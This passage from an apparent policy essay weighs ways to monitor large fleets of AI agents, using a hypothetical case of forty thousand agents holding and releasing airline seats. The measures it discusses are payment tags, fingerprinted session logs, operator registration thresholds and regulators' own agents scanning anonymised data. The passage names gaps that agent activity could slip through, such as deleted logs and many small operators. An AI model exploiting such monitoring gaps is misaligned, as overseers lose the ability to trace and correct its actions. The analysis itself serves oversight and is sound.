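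Tags on card payments would miss these agents, because an agent that releases a seat never pays for it. Blue sheets had the same gap for cancelled orders. To close it, airlines would have to become gatekeepers themselves and require a tag for each reservation. Tagging payments is still the most practical place to start, because the card networks have already begun doing it and the tag need not include the customer's conversation with her agent.

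The operator's own logs would contain the fullest account of what the forty thousand agents did and why, but that account would be lost if the operator deleted the logs before anyone suspected it. *Agentic process evidence* describes a useful safeguard for changes to software. The record of each change names the agent and model and gives the session log's location and digital fingerprint. If anyone edits the log later, the fingerprint no longer matches. An authority could hold the fingerprints and leave the private text with the operator, although a matching fingerprint would not prove that the log was complete to begin with.

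Requiring operators to register above a threshold number of agents would give the airline someone to contact. An operator with forty thousand active agents would probably have to register, and so would OpenAI, including for its internal tests if the threshold covered them. But forty thousand people who each ran one copy of the same free program would fall below the threshold. A threshold based on numbers could also miss a single agent that does something dangerous, so some activities would need to be subject to registration regardless of the number of agents.

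*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes combining central and local oversight of finance. Firms would keep the detailed data and control their own models, while regulators' AI agents would look for suspicious patterns in anonymised data from many firms. Independent auditors would check the system. A regulator could find the forty thousand agents this way without holding anyone's travel history, then ask the operator for details. Firms would still have to send their data in a common format, which is easier to require of banks than of airlines, shops and benefit offices.
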